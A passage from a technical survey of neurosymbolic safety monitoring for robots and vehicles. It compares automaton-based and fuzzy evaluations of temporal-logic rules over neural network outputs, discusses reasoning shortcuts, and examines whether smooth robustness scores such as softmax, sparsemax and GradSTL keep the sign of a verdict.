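The guarantee also covers only missed detections, so a threshold large enough to pass every image would satisfy it. False detections are tolerable for "always avoid the obstacle", where they cause needless stops. For "eventually put the object in the box", however, a false detection makes the monitor report success while the object is still in the gripper. Calibration also needs a simulator, a gripper sensor or a person to label whether the predicate is true in the calibration runs.

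Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, object that ETL has no certified bounds on its verdicts. Kapoor and colleagues prove the guarantee above only for individual predicates, not for whole formulas. Hoxha and colleagues also use a reusable vector, but they give each number in it a name and a unit. Their network uses camera images to predict the robustness of each condition in a fixed list of simple conditions about the recent past, such as "the gap was at least 5 metres throughout the last 4 seconds".

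Suppose calibration shows, at the chosen confidence level, that no prediction is more than 0.5 metres too high. If the network predicts +2 metres for the gap and +0.8 metres for the distance to a pedestrian, the true values are at least +1.5 and +0.3 metres. The rule that joins the two conditions with "and" then has a robustness of at least +0.3 metres. The same calibration works for any combination of the listed conditions using "and" and "or", so engineers can change the rule without retraining the network. In tests on real driving data from Waymo, the bounds held as often as the chosen confidence level requires.

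Such a result is much closer to "distance is at least 5 metres" than any ETL verdict is. But engineers must list the conditions before training and have true distances to train on, so they cannot use the method for situations that they can only show in a photograph.

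## Applying logic to a network's outputs

Engineers can also keep the specification outside the network. The network processes one camera frame at a time and estimates how likely each basic fact is, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "brake on". A separate logic module uses these estimates to check whether the whole sequence of frames satisfies the specification.

This division leaves the network to recognise things such as pedestrians, which it can learn from examples, and leaves the rules to a formula. A rule such as "after a warning, the brake must be on in the next frame" takes one line to state exactly, whereas a network might need thousands of recordings to learn it and could still get it wrong. Engineers can test the network on single images and check the rule by reading it. When a verdict is wrong, they can look for the frame that the network misclassified. They can also change the rule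 without retraining the network, as long as the new rule uses the same facts. The formula still applies when the system runs, unlike a specification loss, which is used only in training. Its predicates have names, whereas Embedding Temporal Logic defines predicates by distances between vectors.

Applying logic to a network's outputs assumes that its "pedestrian" output corresponds to actual pedestrians. Engineers can check this directly if they have labelled images. But in much of the research, the network learns only from whole sequences, each with a single label for whether it obeys or breaks the rule. Training must then give every symbol a meaning consistent with those labels, a task called weakly supervised symbol grounding.

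### From a formula to an automaton

The logic module is often a finite automaton, a state machine like those that Bauer and colleagues compile from LTL, which updates its state after each frame. To build one from an LTLf formula, software works out what the rest of the sequence must satisfy after each possible frame. For the braking rule above, G(warning → X brake), a frame without a warning leaves the requirement unchanged. After a warning, the rest of the sequence must satisfy the same rule and also begin with the brake on. If it begins with the brake off, the rule is violated whatever follows. These three cases become the states "no brake required", "brake required" and "violated". A sequence satisfies the rule only if it ends in "no brake required", because one that ends in "brake required" has no next frame in which the brake could be on.

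The rule "never a hazard" needs only two states. When the facts are certain, the automaton is always in exactly one of them. When they are uncertain, it keeps a probability for each. Suppose a network gives three frames independent hazard probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1:

| After frame | Hazard probability | Clear so far | Hazard seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
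| 2 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.648 | 0.352 |

The probability that the sequence satisfies the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. For any automaton, the calculation is

P(satisfied) = s₀ · T₁ · T₂ · … · Tₙ · f

Here s₀ lists the starting probabilities of the states, and f has a 1 for each state in which the sequence may end and a 0 for the others. Tₜ is a table of the probabilities that frame t moves the automaton from one state to another. Every step is a multiplication or an addition, so a gradient can pass back through the automaton to the network.

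### What 0.648 and 0.8 mean

Fuzzy logic treats the network's outputs as degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In its simplest version, "and" takes the minimum and "or" takes the maximum, as in robustness. The three frames are clear to degrees 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so "never a hazard" is true to degree 0.8.

If the network's estimates are accurate and the frames are independent, 0.648 is the probability that the whole sequence is clear, so about 648 in 1,000 such sequences contain no hazard. The 0.8 is the probability that the most doubtful frame is clear. It is an upper limit on the probability for the whole sequence, because a sequence cannot be more likely to be clear than any one of its frames. The two probabilities are equal only if frame 2 contains a hazard whenever frame 1 or frame 3 does.

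Whether the product or the minimum is more useful depends on how the frames are related. Suppose a network assigns a hazard probability of 0.1 to each of ten successive frames because of the same shadow. Multiplying the probabilities that each frame is clear gives a 35 percent chance that the road is clear, although ten views of one shadow are hardly more alarming than one. The minimum stays at 0.9. If the frames instead show ten different junctions, 35 percent is right and the minimum understates a serious risk. A monitor that raises an alarm below 0.5 would do so with the product but not with the minimum.

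Another version, Łukasiewicz logic, adds up the probabilities that each frame is not clear. For the three frames it gives 1 − (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6, the lowest possible probability of a clear sequence however the frames are related. The true probability therefore lies between 0.6 and 0.8 if the single-frame estimates are accurate.

Product fuzzy logic computes "a and b" as ab and "a or b" as a + b − ab. It also gives 0.648 here, but it is wrong when facts exclude each other. If a car is either braking or stopped, each with probability 0.5, then "braking or stopped" is certain, but product fuzzy logic gives it 0.75. Over ten such frames, its value for "always braking or stopped" falls to 0.06.

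### DeepDFA, NeSyA and weighted automata

An early system for image sequences, from 2023, passes a network's outputs through an automaton using product fuzzy logic. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) calls it FuzzyA. NeSyA, short for neurosymbolic automata, uses probabilities instead. For each possible move between states, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations of facts that allow the move, so "braking or stopped" gets the correct probability of 1. This sum, called weighted model counting, can be slow to compute, because ten facts that can be true together have 1,024 combinations. NeSyA therefore compiles the condition for each move into a circuit that computes the sum more efficiently.

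Both systems need someone to supply the rule, whereas DeepDFA learns the automaton from data. It replaces the fixed moves between states with adjustable probabilities, which gradient descent can train.

*Deep Weighted Finite Automata* (Casone and Peñaloza, July 2026) proposes an automaton whose transitions get their weights from the network at each frame. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives the probability that the sequence satisfies the rule. Taking the path with the largest product instead gives the most likely sequence of facts that satisfies the rule.

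Casone and Peñaloza's worked example uses the braking rule, written as G(a → X b), where a means "warning" and b means "brake". In the first frame, the network gives a probability of 0.6 to a warning without braking and 0.4 to neither. In the second, it gives 0.8 to braking alone, 0.1 to neither, 0.05 to a warning alone and 0.05 to both. They calculate a probability of 0.87 that the sequence satisfies the rule, but the correct answer is 0.84. Their automaton returns to its "nothing owed" state when a new warning arrives together with the required braking, although the new warning requires braking in the following frame. The mistake does not affect the general method, but it shows that exact arithmetic can still produce a wrong probability if the automaton is built incorrectly.

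Using the most likely compliant sequence also requires care. In a second example, the likeliest reading of the two frames is "brake, warning", which breaks the rule because the sequence ends there. The likeliest reading that obeys the rule is "brake, brake", and Casone and Peñaloza suggest that it can correct the network's error. This correction makes sense for a business process already known to have followed the rules. In a safety monitor it would be circular, because the monitor would assume that the rule held in order to interpret the evidence about whether it held. In this example, the probability that it held is only 0.22.

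During a run, the automaton can give the probability that the sequence would satisfy the rule if it ended now. It can also give the probability that the verdict can no longer change, which extends the verdict "not yet decided" to uncertain facts. After two frames of the hazard example, the probability is 0.28 that the rule has been irreversibly violated and 0.72 that the verdict is not yet decided.

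### Skipping the automaton

An automaton must track every combination of duties. One copy of the braking rule has two states in which the sequence can still succeed, so four copies about different events can need 2⁴ = 16 such states, plus one for violation. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Casone and Peñaloza reply that practical formulas rarely come near this limit. But training must also step through the automaton one frame at a time, for every sequence in every round.

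*T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) avoids the automaton by evaluating the formula directly with the fuzzy minimum and maximum. The method first combines the rule and the label y into one formula, which states that y is true exactly when the sequence obeys the rule. It sets y to 0 and looks for small changes to y and to the network's outputs that make the combined formula fully true. For a single "and", "or" or "not", the smallest such change can be calculated directly, so the method works backwards through the parts of the rule and repeats the process. The new value of y is the prediction, and training compares it with the true label.

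The tests of T-ILR used sequences of handwritten digits, each with only a yes-or-no label. The table gives the share of single images that the trained network recognised when each frame showed one symbol, averaged over five rules. The automaton method is the original FuzzyA.

| Symbols | Longest sequence | Automaton method | T-ILR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 89.7%, 4.1 minutes | 100%, 0.8 minutes |
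| 2 | 20 | 69.6%, 9.9 minutes | 99.8%, 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 5 | 40.6%, 29.3 minutes | 49.5%, 0.9 minutes |
| 4 | 20 | 25.3%, 44.6 minutes | 60.5%, 4.3 minutes |

In the last row, two of the automaton's five runs hit the one-hour limit, and its accuracy was no better than guessing among four symbols. T-ILR had a smaller lead, 87.9 percent to 84.1 percent, on an easier existing benchmark with 20 rules and sequences of up to four frames.

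A year later, Andreoni and colleagues changed the picture with a broader comparison. Their new method, ∂LTLf, also evaluates the formula directly but lets the user choose the minimum, product or Łukasiewicz version. They built rules from one to four patterns, such as "every A is eventually followed by a B", with each pattern adding two classes of image. Every frame contained three images of digits or clothing, and every sequence had 2 to 10 frames. The networks learned from 800 sequences with one label each. The results for the hardest rules, with eight classes, are averages over two sets of rules, two kinds of image and ten runs:

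| Method | Images correct | Sequences correct | Logic time per round of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂LTLf, product version | 89.2% | 96.0% | 0.06 seconds |
| FuzzyA, newer loss | 88.9% | 96.0% | 3.5 seconds |
| NeSyA | 87.6% | 95.7% | 7.8 seconds |
| T-ILR | 19.9% | 86.2% | 0.4 seconds |
| FuzzyA, original loss | 19.7% | 86.7% | 3.3 seconds |

T-ILR's performance fell sharply, while FuzzyA did well with a new loss function. The original loss combined the final states with fuzzy operators, whereas the new one adds up the values of the accepting states and compares the sum with the label. This change explains most of FuzzyA's improvement. T-ILR is still faster, but its earlier advantage in accuracy probably came from FuzzyA's original loss and not from avoiding the automaton.

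T-ILR failed because the minimum applies the whole correction to one image, as it does with robustness, while the product version spreads it over all of them. With many classes and patterns, training then depends heavily on which image receives the correction. The minimum version of ∂LTLf matched T-ILR's accuracy exactly. The Łukasiewicz version reached only 37.6 percent on images, because its gradient disappears when the doubts (1 minus each degree of truth) add up to more than 1. For "always" over five frames, the average degree of truth must exceed 0.8 for there to be any gradient. Only 1 in 120 of the possible inputs meets this condition, and a network's outputs rarely do early in training.

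Sequence length mattered less for accuracy than the choice of fuzzy logic. With four classes and up to 200 frames, ∂LTLf, NeSyA and the improved FuzzyA stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of each other on images. With eight classes, differences appeared:

| Method | Sequences correct, 20 frames | Sequences correct, 200 frames | Logic time, 20 frames | Logic time, 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
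| ∂LTLf | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.16 seconds | 1.57 seconds |
| FuzzyA, newer loss | 94.0% | 86.3% | 2.32 seconds | 23.84 seconds |
| NeSyA | 95.5% | 92.9% | 3.43 seconds | 32.58 seconds |

These times exclude building the automaton, and including it would widen the gap. The four-class rule used only "always" and "eventually", which ∂LTLf can compute for all frames in parallel, so its time stayed at about 0.008 seconds regardless of sequence length. The eight-class rule used "until", which ∂LTLf still evaluates one frame at a time.

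In training, the exact probabilities in NeSyA brought no clear gain in accuracy over the product approximation and took far more time. However, the test rules were shallow combinations of standard patterns, and the product approximation's errors may matter more in deeply nested rules. The comparison could also differ at run time, because an automaton only updates a few probabilities when a new frame arrives, whereas ∂LTLf works backwards from the last frame and so needs another pass through the sequence for each new frame.

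### Right verdicts from wrong symbols

Sequence accuracy is a poor measure of whether the symbols are right. Andreoni and colleagues also trained networks in which a transformer replaced the logic. With two classes, these networks judged more than 99 percent of sequences correctly but named only 66 to 72 percent of the images correctly. The transformer could learn to interpret whatever names the first network used.

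A fixed formula rules out many of the wrong meanings a network could give its symbols, but not all. A network that satisfies the logic with wrong meanings has learned a reasoning shortcut. *LTLZinc* (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with pairs of images that show 0 or 1, where the label indicates whether the two digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right, and training is as likely to produce this reading as the correct one.

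The same holds for any rule that requires all symbols in a frame to differ. Let r be a renaming that permutes the ten digits. Two digits x and y differ exactly when r(x) and r(y) differ, so the rule gives the same result on every frame before and after the renaming. The loss is therefore also the same, and more data cannot distinguish the correct labeling from the renamed one. There are 10! = 3,628,800 such renamings, and only one is correct. Common temporal rules can have a similar symmetry. For example, "A and B must never both occur" means the same thing if A and B swap names.

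If a network learns "pedestrian" and "cyclist" the wrong way round from a rule that treats them alike, the swap does no harm while that rule stays the same. But if engineers then add "always stop for a pedestrian", the car will apply the new rule to cyclists instead. One of the main reasons for separating the logic from the network was to let engineers change the rule without retraining. A reasoning shortcut like this one removes that ability, and no test of the original rule can detect it.

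The data can create shortcuts as well. A network trained on labels that give the sum of two digits usually learns to identify the digits correctly. Although 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum, other pairs in the data rule out the wrong readings. Lorello and colleagues describe a variant in which the network sees pairs of even digits first, then pairs of odd digits, and never a mixed pair, which makes wrong readings much more likely. Rules over time can add more shortcuts because each frame can have its own set, and in the worst case the total is the product of the number in each frame.

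### LTLZinc

LTLZinc generates sequences of images from a temporal rule and a set of relations between the images, such as "X is less than Y + Z". Lorello and colleagues used it to create six tasks. Each task has 400 sequences, 40 of them for testing, and comes in a short version of 10 to 20 frames and a long version of 50 to 100. In their system, one network names the images, a second module checks the relations, and a third then predicts the automaton's next state. The second and third modules can be either logic or small networks.

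Unlike Andreoni and colleagues, they gave the system the correct answer at every stage, including the names of the images. The results therefore show how well the parts work together when shortcuts are largely prevented. The table gives the share of short test sequences that the best system of each kind classified correctly. Guessing would score about 0.5. The logic for the relations is Scallop, which uses only the most probable explanation for each relation.

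| Rule | Logic for relations and states | Logic for relations, network for states | Networks for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Always: Y comes before Z exactly when three other images match two frames later | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 2. Always: if Y comes before Z three times running, three other images match in the next frame | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3. X is less than Y + Z until the next frame shows three different digits | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
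| 4. The same rule, with clothing for Y and Z | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 5. Always: W + X = Y + Z in every other frame | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 6. Always: two sums alternate | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Using logic for both stages worked well only for the "until" rules, probably because errors accumulate. A system that gets 92 percent of relations right will get 15 in a row right only 29 percent of the time. In an "always" rule, a single misreading can send the automaton to "violated" for good, so it rejects many sequences that obey the rule. An "until" rule may be settled within a few frames, after which misreadings do not matter. On the long sequences, accuracy with logic for both stages fell from 0.71 to 0.57 on the second rule but stayed at 0.96 on the third, which fits this explanation. Unlike an exact automaton, a learned module can become tolerant of typical misreadings.

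Joining separate logic modules adds errors. In one example from Lorello and colleagues, the probability that two relations both fail is 0.03. Multiplying the exact probabilities for each relation gives 0.018, which is wrong because the relations share an image and are not independent. Using only the most probable explanation for each relation gives 0.41. A single module that handled the relations and the automaton together would avoid these errors, but they expect it to be slower and harder to train.

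The scores are rough because each test sequence is worth 2.5 percentage points and each average covers at most three runs, excluding runs in which training failed to converge. On the fifth rule, image accuracy varied widely across the runs that used logic for both stages, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.51.

### Rules from safety-critical systems

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems* (Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues, December 2025) applied the same staged design to three patterns that engineers use for safety rules. "Immediate failure" requires one event to be absent from the frame after another event. "Liveness" requires a response at some point after every event of one kind. "Real-time response" requires the response to arrive within a period marked out by two further events. Each frame contained three spectrograms (images of sound)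 from ten classes of city noise. Each pattern had 1,000 sequences of 10 to 25 frames, with 100 sequences used for testing.

| Pattern | Images correct, with logic | Next state correct, with logic | Sequences correct, with logic | Sequences correct, networks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate failure | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Liveness | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Real-time response | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

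Guessing gives 0.50 for whole sequences. Logic helped with the first two patterns, but the system did no better than guessing on the third, which was the most complex. This was true even though it had the correct rule and the right answers at every stage of training. Lorello and colleagues trace the failure to the module that predicts the next state, which fitted the training sequences far better than new ones. Errors in naming the images must also have contributed. If the network names 80 percent of images correctly and its errors are independent, it will name all three images in a frame correctly 51 percent of the time.

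The study tests the structure of safety rules more than their content. Its basic events are arithmetic relations between class numbers, such as whether the third is the last digit of the sum of the first two. A real monitor would more often need to recognise one distinct event, such as an alarm, which is easier than identifying three sounds at once. But the study's best result, 71 percent, is far below what a safety monitor would need.

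### Fixing the meaning of the symbols

The most direct remedy is to label some frames. If the network separates the classes cleanly but gives them the wrong names, one label per class is enough to correct the names, or ten labels for ten digits. More are needed if the network has merged two classes or split one.

Lorello and colleagues began every LTLZinc run with one pass through the training data using image labels alone. Without this pass, training diverged on all but very simple tasks, because a new network misreads most images and the logic then outputs a violation nearly every time. This is good evidence that labels help training to start, but they did not measure how many shortcuts the labels prevented. Labels are not always necessary. Andreoni and colleagues used none, and their product version still recognised 85 to 93 percent of images with eight classes. They argue that labels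 for single frames are usually unavailable in practice. That is more convincing for business records or unusual machine faults than for pedestrians, because car makers have many labelled pictures of them.

Richer rules can also separate the symbols. Whether "X is less than Y" is true can change when two digits swap names, so this rule excludes most of the renamings that "all symbols differ" allows. Lorello and colleagues point out that ordering makes shortcuts much less likely, though still possible, but they did not test it as a remedy. The ∂LTLf results give some support for richer rules, because the rules in that experiment assign different roles to different classes and the network learned most of the names correctly. However, image accuracy fell from 99.9 percent with two classes to 89.2 percent with eight. Each added pattern also brought two new classes, so the experiment cannot show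 what richer rules would achieve with the number of classes held fixed. Engineers can add rules during training without changing the safety rule itself, provided that they have labels for the added rules.

A single network's confidence cannot warn engineers of a shortcut, because a network that has swapped two names can be 99 percent sure of both. LTLZinc includes learned adjustments that make its probabilities more realistic, but they never change which class is most probable, so they cannot undo a swap. Comparing several networks is more promising. If the labels allow many namings, networks with different starting weights may learn different ones, and their disagreement about single images would expose the problem even if they agree about every sequence. The evidence for this is indirect. In the ∂LTLf experiments, once there were four classes, image accuracy varied widely between runs with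 the minimum and Łukasiewicz versions but very little with the product version, which had learned the right names. Agreement between networks does not prove that their names are right, because the same gap in the training data can lead them all to the same wrong name.

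## Does the trainable version keep the specification's meaning?

A network can learn the wrong rule even if it assigns every symbol the right meaning, because training usually uses a numerical version of the formula. This version may give a positive score to a signal that breaks the rule or a negative score to one that obeys it.

Smooth robustness spreads the gradient across many readings, so they all affect the score, and together they can outweigh the reading that decides the verdict. The exact minimum and maximum never allow this, but training with them is slow because only one reading gets the gradient.

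*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no operation on two real numbers has all three properties a trainable "and" should have: repeating a condition does not change the score, the grouping of conditions does not matter, and raising either input always raises the score. The exact minimum ignores the larger input, so raising that input does not raise the score. Log-sum-exp, the smooth version described earlier for stlcg, changes the score when a condition repeats, and averages usually change it when the grouping changes.

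### How softmax reverses a verdict

In their paper on TLINet, Li and colleagues give an example with the rule "eventually in [1,4], s above 1" and the signal 2, 1.1, 0.9, 0 and −1 at steps 0 to 4. The margins inside the window are 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2. The signal is above 1 at step 1, so it satisfies the rule with a robustness of 0.1.

Ordinary softmax replaces the maximum with a weighted average, in which a reading with margin x has a weight proportional to exp(βx). Sparse softmax, which Li and colleagues designed for TLINet, scales the margins before computing the weights. With β = 1, the methods compare as follows:

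| Step | Margin | Weight, exact maximum | Weight, softmax | Weight, sparse softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.440 | 0.881 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.119 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.146 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 0.054 | under 0.00001 |
| **Score** | | **0.1** | **−0.246** | **0.076** |

Softmax indicates a violation because steps 3 and 4 have large negative margins, despite their small weights. Together they subtract 0.254 from the score, while the reading that satisfies the rule adds only 0.044.

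For "always", softmax errs in the more dangerous direction because it can score a violation as satisfied. A car that is 0.1 metres too close at one second and 1 metre clear of the limit at the next has broken the rule, but at β = 1 it scores +0.17.

A larger β reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. At β = 10, softmax also gives Li and colleagues' example a positive score, 0.076. But if the best margin were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the score would be −0.018. Whatever β engineers choose, some signals will satisfy the rule by such a small margin that softmax still gives them a negative score.

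### Sparse softmax

Sparse softmax solves this by adjusting the scale to each signal:

1. Multiply each margin by its window weight, so that readings outside the window become 0.
2. Take the absolute value of the largest result, or 1 if that result is 0. In the example it is 0.1.
3. Divide each result from step 1 by this number and multiply it by a constant h. With h = 1, the four margins in the window become 1, −1, −10 and −20.
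4. Compute softmax weights from the scaled margins, drop those outside the window, and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
5. Use these weights to average the original margins.

The score has the same sign as the exact maximum if

h · exp(βh) > (n − 1) / (e · β)

where n is the number of readings. The left side is what the best reading adds to the weighted sum of scaled margins when the rule holds. No other reading can subtract more than 1/(eβ), so the condition ensures that the best reading outweighs all the others combined. If no margin is positive, their average cannot be positive either.

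The condition holds in the example because 2.72 is greater than 1.47. With h = β = 1, it holds for up to 8 readings. Longer signals need a larger product βh, but the required value grows slowly, from 2.3 for 60 readings to 4.5 for 1,000.

The condition preserves only the sign of the score. Raising the margin at step 2 from −0.1 to −0.05 brings that reading closer to satisfying the rule but lowers the score from 0.076 to 0.073, because the reading gains weight while its margin is still negative. This matters more for a network that plans a signal than for TLINet, which fits a formula to fixed recordings. Smoothing also helps less near the boundary. If the best margin were 0.01, the reading with that margin would get 99.998 percent of the weight, close to the 100 percent it would get under the exact maximum.

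### Averaged max

TLINet uses sparse softmax for "always" and "eventually". For "and" and "or" it uses averaged max, the expected maximum over every combination of open and closed gates, given each gate's probability p of being open. With n gates there are 2ⁿ combinations, but Li and colleagues avoid listing them by sorting the robustness values from highest to lowest:

p₁x₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂x₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃x₃ + …

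The highest value counts whenever its gate is open. Each of the others counts only if its own gate is open and the gates of all higher values are closed.

Suppose an "or" joins two subformulas with robustness +1 and −2, and their gates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Averaged max gives 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 2 = −0.12, which indicates a violation. But both probabilities are above TLINet's cut-off of 0.5, so the decoded formula includes both subformulas and is satisfied, with robustness +1. With both gates at 0.95, the network's score is 0.855, and with both at 1, it is exactly 1.

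Averaged max is exact once every gate has reached 0 or 1, because only one combination is then possible. The p(1 − p) term in TLINet's loss pushes the gates towards these values but doesn't guarantee that they reach them. Engineers can check for discrepancies by evaluating the decoded formula with exact robustness on the same signals and comparing its verdicts with the network's.

### Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness

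Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep the sign correct by checking the verdict before computing the score. For "always", if any margin is zero or negative, the score is the sum of the negative margins divided by the number of readings. If all margins are positive, the score is a geometric mean:

((1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) … (1 + xₙ))^(1/n) − 1

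"Eventually" works the other way round, averaging the positive margins if there are any. The method requires values between −1 and 1. Halving the margins in the softmax example brings them into this range and gives a score of 0.05/4 = 0.0125, which has the correct sign.

Unlike exact robustness, this score also reflects how long a violation lasts. Before scaling, a car that spends one second out of five at 4 metres scores −0.2, and a car that spends all five there scores −1. Mehdipour and colleagues planned routes for a simulated robot, then added random noise to its controls. Routes planned with log-sum-exp broke the rule in 58 percent of runs, compared with 41 percent for routes planned with the researchers' own score.

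The main drawback is that the score jumps at the boundary between violation and satisfaction, which training has to cross. If "and" joins a condition scoring 0.5 with one scoring just above 0, the combined score is 0.22, but it drops to 0 as soon as the second condition's score reaches 0. The 2019 definition also leaves out the "until" operator.

Li and colleagues add that backpropagation through this score does not scale, and they say this limits the bearing-fault network described earlier to small data sets. They give no timings. The time needed to check the signs grows only linearly with the number of readings, so the difficulty may be that signals in the same batch need different formulas.

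### Log-sum-exp and "until"

Log-sum-exp replaces the maximum with (1/β) · ln(Σ exp(βxᵢ)). According to *ScanSTL* (2026), a paper on a tool for computing robustness in parallel, the result exceeds the exact maximum of n values by at most ln(n)/β. A violated "eventually" requirement can therefore get a positive score, which counts as satisfaction. With β = 1, for example, four margins of −0.1 give a score of +1.29, although their exact maximum is −0.1.

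*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows that "until" makes this error more likely. The robustness of "until" is a maximum over the possible switch times. If the worst violation comes before the first switch time, all the switch times can have the same score, and log-sum-exp then makes its largest possible error. In the paper's example, a simulated robot must stay out of a red area until it is in a green one. The robot cuts 1.5 centimetres into the red area, waits just outside, and is then in the green area at all 21 possible switch times. Its exact robustness is −0.015 metres, but log-sum-exp gives +0.024.

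Subtracting the largest possible error, ln(n)/β, from the maximum prevents this. But as the robot waits longer, more harmless readings share the gradient, so less of it reaches the readings inside the red area. Damera and colleagues instead use sparsemax, which is different from TLINet's sparse softmax. For a maximum, a reading with margin x has weight max(x − θ, 0)/γ, where γ sets the smoothing and θ is chosen so that the weights add to 1. Readings with margins at or below θ have zero weight. Each operator lowers the score by at most γ/2, however many readings there are.

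The table compares these methods with generalised-mean robustness, a later method related to the arithmetic-geometric mean. For each score, an optimiser started from the robot's path and looked for the path with the least effort that still had an acceptable score. The last column gives the exact robustness of the resulting path.

| Method | Score on the violating path | Gradient share of the violation, 3-second wait | Same, 130-second wait | Exact robustness after optimisation |
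|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | +0.024 | 0.68 | 0.19 | −0.058 |
| Log-sum-exp, corrected | −0.076 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.045 |
| Generalised mean | −0.0001 | 0.043 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 1 | 1 | 0.087 |

With plain log-sum-exp, the optimiser settled on a path almost 6 centimetres inside the red area.

Sparsemax and corrected log-sum-exp never score above the exact robustness, so a positive score proves that the signal satisfies the rule, but a signal with a negative score may satisfy it too. In Li and colleagues' example, sparsemax scores a satisfying signal +0.0625 with γ = 0.1 but −0.025 with γ = 0.4. Underestimating robustness suits planning, where rejecting a good plan is usually less harmful than accepting a bad one, but a classifier such as TLINet needs both signs to be right. Underestimating can also make planning fail. In a 40-second robot-arm task, 3 of 32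 sparsemax runs never met their own constraint.

The proof covers only the sampled readings, so the robot could still break the rule between them. The zero weights also save computation. In a follow-up, *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (November 2026) used these weights to solve planning problems up to 27 times faster than with corrected log-sum-exp in standard software.

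### What GradSTL proves

GradSTL, the 2025 tool by Chevallier and colleagues, can evaluate any STL formula on unevenly spaced readings. It does this by moving through the signal one reading at a time and subtracting the time since the previous reading from the formula's time window. For "eventually in [5,10]" with readings at 0, 2.3, 3.9 and 7.7 seconds, the window becomes [2.7,7.7], then [1.1,6.1], then [−2.7,2.3]. The last window contains 0, so the reading at 7.7 seconds counts.

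GradSTL uses log-sum-exp with a smoothing level γ, which corresponds to 1/β. Chevallier and colleagues proved two theorems in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The soundness theorem concerns the limit of the smooth score as γ approaches 0:

- If the limit is positive, the signal satisfies the formula.
- If the limit is negative, the signal violates the formula.

The theorem does not cover a limit of exactly 0, and it gives no guarantee at any finite level of smoothing. Suppose "or" joins two conditions that both fail by 0.1, so the exact robustness is −0.1. GradSTL's smooth maximum gives −0.03 at γ = 0.1, which has the right sign, but +0.59 at γ = 1, which has the wrong sign. For any signal with a non-zero limit, a small enough γ gives the right sign, but how small γ must be depends on the signal.

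The other theorem, that GradSTL computes the correct derivative of the smooth score, holds for every γ above 0. Training therefore follows the correct gradient, but the score may have the wrong sign. After training with smoothing, engineers can set γ to 0 so that the same code uses the exact minimum and maximum.

Even then, the size of the score is not the usual margin, because GradSTL's published definition tests whether a reading is inside the window by putting the window's offset, in seconds, into the same minimum and maximum as the margins. For example, if a car is at 4 metres at second 0 and at 9 metres afterwards, the rule "always in [0,4], distance at least 5" has an ordinary robustness of −1. GradSTL's definition gives 0, the only value that the soundness theorem does not cover.

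Isabelle also generates the OCaml program from the definitions used in the proofs. The deep-learning library PyTorch calls this program to get the score and the derivative. Generating the program removes the risk of a programmer miscopying the mathematics, but users still have to trust the translation into OCaml. The proofs also assume exact real numbers, while PyTorch rounds. *ScanSTL* doesn't guarantee the numerical behavior of its own smooth code in every case, because extreme values can break its assumptions.

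In the published experiment, a simulated medical robot had 50 seconds to visit a medicine cabinet and then a patient's bedside, spending 5 seconds at each, and return to its dock. It had to obey a speed limit and avoid a desk, a chair and the bed. Chevallier and colleagues started with straight lines between the stops and took 50 unevenly spaced readings, with more where collisions were likely. After 500 rounds of optimisation, the path satisfied the formula.

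The GradSTL paper calls this neurosymbolic learning, but the optimiser adjusted the readings along the path directly and did not train a network. The experiment shows that the gradient works for a complicated nested formula, at least on one path. It provides no evidence about how a network trained with GradSTL would behave in a new room.

### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

A proof that the evaluator is correct means that the score agrees with the formula. A proof of convergence would mean that training reaches a satisfying score. A proof about the trained network means that its outputs satisfy the formula, including on new inputs. None of these implies the others:

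| Method | Evaluator is correct | Training converges | Trained network satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| stlcg with exact minimum and maximum | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| TLINet | Sign only, if the sparse softmax condition holds and all gates are at 0 or 1 | No guarantee | Does not apply: the network is a formula that classifies signals |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | Sign only | No guarantee | No guarantee |
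| Sparsemax | A positive score proves satisfaction | No guarantee | No guarantee, but any plan with a positive score satisfies the formula |
| GradSTL | Sign only in the limit; derivative at every γ above 0 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| BarrierNet | Not its purpose | No guarantee | Yes, if the model is accurate and a permitted action always exists |
| Verification after training | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Yes, for the inputs covered, if the proof succeeds |

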